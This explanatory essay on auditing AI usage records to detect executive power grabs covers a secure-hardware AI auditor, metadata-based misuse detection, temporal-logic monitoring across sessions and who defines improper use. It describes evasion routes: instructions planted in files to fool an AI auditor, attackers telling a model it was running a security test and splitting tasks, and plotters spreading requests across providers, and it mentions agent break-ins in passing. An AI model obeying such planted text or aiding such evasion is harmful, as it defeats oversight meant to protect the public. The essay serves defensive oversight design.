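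For capabilities too dangerous to share, Davidson and colleagues suggest the simpler approach of saving the transcripts and giving them to several trusted parties from the start. Nobody would have to argue for access later, but any recipient could leak them, and a government would resist sharing military or intelligence work so widely.

### An agreed program in secure hardware

A reviewer could also ask questions about the transcript without reading it. *Agentic Witnessing* (Rowstron, 2026) describes a design in which an AI auditor runs inside a trusted execution environment and reads the private files. An outside investigator sends the auditor questions, and it can answer only "true", "false", "unsure" or "error". Both the investigator and the owner of the files can inspect the auditor's code beforehand.

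For the specimen entry, an investigator might ask, "Does any document let the president stay in office after losing an election?" and then, "Does any document list judges to remove from office?" If both answers were "true", a court would have good grounds to open the file. For the flood plan, both answers should be "false".

The program keeps a record of what it has read as a chain of hashes. Each new hash is

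Hᵢ = H(Hᵢ₋₁ ‖ qᵢ ‖ aᵢ),

where qᵢ is the auditor's latest request for information from the files and aᵢ is what it received. Since every hash includes the one before it, nobody can later remove or replace a step unnoticed. The first hash covers the files themselves, so designers could tie it to the one in the public log.

The design also caps how much an investigator can learn. Four possible answers carry at most two bits of information, a bit being the amount in one yes-or-no answer. With a budget of 40 questions, the limit is

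40 × log₂ 4 = 80 bits.

This is too little information to reconstruct a long document or a 256-bit password. Limiting the number of questions gives less protection to a short, sensitive fact, because one question could reveal whether the police were investigating a named politician. So the panel would have to approve the questions as well as count them.

Rowstron tested a prototype on the code behind 21 computer science papers, asking, for example, whether the code implemented the system described in the paper. Such questions have fairly definite answers, but it is much harder to decide whether a decree is a precaution or a pretext.

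The owner of the files can cheat by hiding instructions in them, such as a line telling the auditor to ignore any problems. Rowstron concludes that the system cannot reliably keep such text out, because the auditor has to read the files, but the chain of hashes preserves evidence of the cheating. An official who knew that an AI auditor would read the transcript could plant such instructions in their prompts, and the evidence would help only if someone later opened the file.

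The design depends on the cooperation of the organisation under review, which starts the auditor, decides whether to admit the investigator and sets the number of questions. The auditor records its reasons but encrypts them so that only the organisation can read them. This suits a company protecting its code. If a power grab were suspected, the law would have to compel the review, and a court should hold the decryption key.

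The choice of model affects secrecy too. A small model can run entirely inside the secure hardware, but the prototype's more capable models ran elsewhere, so an outside AI company saw some of the files. Everyone must also trust whoever makes or runs the hardware. Ansari rates none of the twenty mechanisms in the survey as adequate against a highly capable state that operates the model itself. The head of state in the executive coup is in that position.

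### What first alerted the laboratories?

Published misuse cases suggest that metadata can start an investigation, but that investigators usually need the contents to finish it. Tamkin and colleagues describe three cases that began when Clio produced a suspicious group of conversations. In one case, many accounts asked Claude for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke the rules, but together they revealed a network of automated accounts. In another, many accounts used the same elaborate prompt to start sexually explicit role-play.

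Software could not have found these similarities without reading the text. In the remaining case, heavy traffic from several accounts led investigators to people reselling access to Claude, so a log of accounts and token counts might have been enough to raise suspicion. In all three cases, authorised staff investigated further before Anthropic closed the accounts.

The espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 left stronger traces in the metadata. The company believed that a Chinese state-backed group had used Claude to attack about thirty organisations. Anthropic described the first sign only as suspicious activity. The attackers made thousands of requests, often several a second, which a detailed log would show. But a lawful security test can run just as fast, and the attackers had told Claude it was carrying one out. They had also divided the work into small tasks that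 looked harmless.

Sometimes the first clue comes from outside. When OpenAI closed accounts linked to an Iranian influence operation in August 2024, it said information published by Microsoft had helped its investigation. In the 2026 break-ins by OpenAI's agents, the useful clues came from network alerts, the victim's own records and a review of past runs.

These examples are skewed towards misuse that laboratories are good at finding, because a case must be noticed before anyone can publish it. Most involve outside customers who broke a company's rules, and none resembles a president's office using an approved account.

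### Plans split across sessions

A plotter could copy the espionage group's method by asking for one harmless-looking piece at a time. For example, an official might ask how other countries have postponed elections. A week later, a colleague might ask for a standard form of emergency order, and a week after that, someone might combine the two. A reviewer who reads each session separately may see only ordinary legal research.

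Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith (2026), in *Formal Methods Meet LLMs*, offer a way to check rules over a long sequence of events. An AI model labels what happens at each step, and a simple program then applies a rule written in formal logic. Suppose *d* means "the model drafts an order extending an official's term" and *q* means "the legislature requests such an order". A rule against drafting one before the legislature asks is

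□¬*d* ∨ (¬*d* U *q*).

The symbol □ means "always", ¬ means "not", ∨ means "or" and U means "until". The formula requires that the model either never drafts such an order or does not draft one until the legislature requests it. If the label *d* appears on 16 March with no earlier *q*, the program reports a violation, however many sessions came in between.

A rule that every emergency order must go to the legislature needs a deadline. If the rule says only that orders must go "eventually", nobody can prove a breach on any given day, because the official can always promise to send the order tomorrow.

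Alamdari and colleagues found that this division of labour worked better than asking an AI model to judge the whole record. AI judges became less accurate as related events moved further apart and as the number of rules grew. When the logic program tracked the order of events, even small models matched or beat the most advanced ones working alone. The paper's examples are commercial rules, such as requiring human authorisation for transactions above $10,000, and the events they cover are easier to label than steps in a coup.

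The labels are still the weak point. If a plotter spreads the drafting of an order across several requests, so that none of them clearly shows it, the model has to recognise the order from its pieces. The plotter could also send half of the requests to another company's model, so that neither company's records contained the whole plan. A shared log would help only if both companies' labels used the same terms and identified the same project.

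### Who decides what is improper?

The suspect may be the person who chooses the rules, such as the ban on extending an official's term. A head of state who controls the agency that runs the models could define preparations to postpone an election as legitimate emergency planning. Every reviewer, classifier and secure program would then clear the decrees postponing the election, because each would be applying that definition correctly.

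An outsider's definition of illegitimate use can also be too broad. Anthropic's usage policy in 2024 banned political campaigning and lobbying. When the company reviewed conversations about that year's US elections, most of what it removed was general campaigning. The rule is clear, but it covers normal democratic politics. If a public log marked such uses as suspicious, governments could use the log against their opponents.

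Davidson and colleagues discuss how AI systems should interpret unclear rules, a problem that people reviewing a log also face. If reviewers follow what the rule's author intended, the author has too much power. If they defer to a committee, the committee could abuse its position. If they follow the text alone, a plotter can look for a loophole. Davidson and colleagues recommend testing rules beforehand on a very large number of difficult cases, including absurd ones.

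One reply is to agree on the rules before anyone is under suspicion and to base them on acts rather than motives. Reviewers are more likely to agree on whether a document extends the president's term than on why the president wanted it. The log could include each version of the rules with its date, and reviewers could judge every entry by the version in force at the time. A president who removed the ban on 1 March, eight days before the specimen entry, would have to do so publicly.

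Such rules will not cover everything. A plotter may find a step that nobody thought to ban, such as a tax inquiry into each judge. A lawful document can also become dangerous later. An honest official might prepare a plan for postponing an election during an epidemic, and a president who lost the next election could misuse it. Reviewers would have been right to clear the plan when the official wrote it.

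The other reply is to use several reviewers who owe their jobs to different institutions. Davidson and colleagues want information to reach the company's employees, independent auditors and legislators from all major parties. Any one reviewer could be allowed to demand a second look, but publishing a finding would require a majority. The president would then have to win over most of the panel to suppress a finding, and a single partisan reviewer could cause delay but not publicly allege a plot on the panel's behalf.

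Independent reviewers may still disagree about the decrees. Some might think a real emergency justified them, and a president would choose a moment when many people thought so. But the reviewers would be arguing about what the documents said, while readers of the public log would see only the words "continuity planning".
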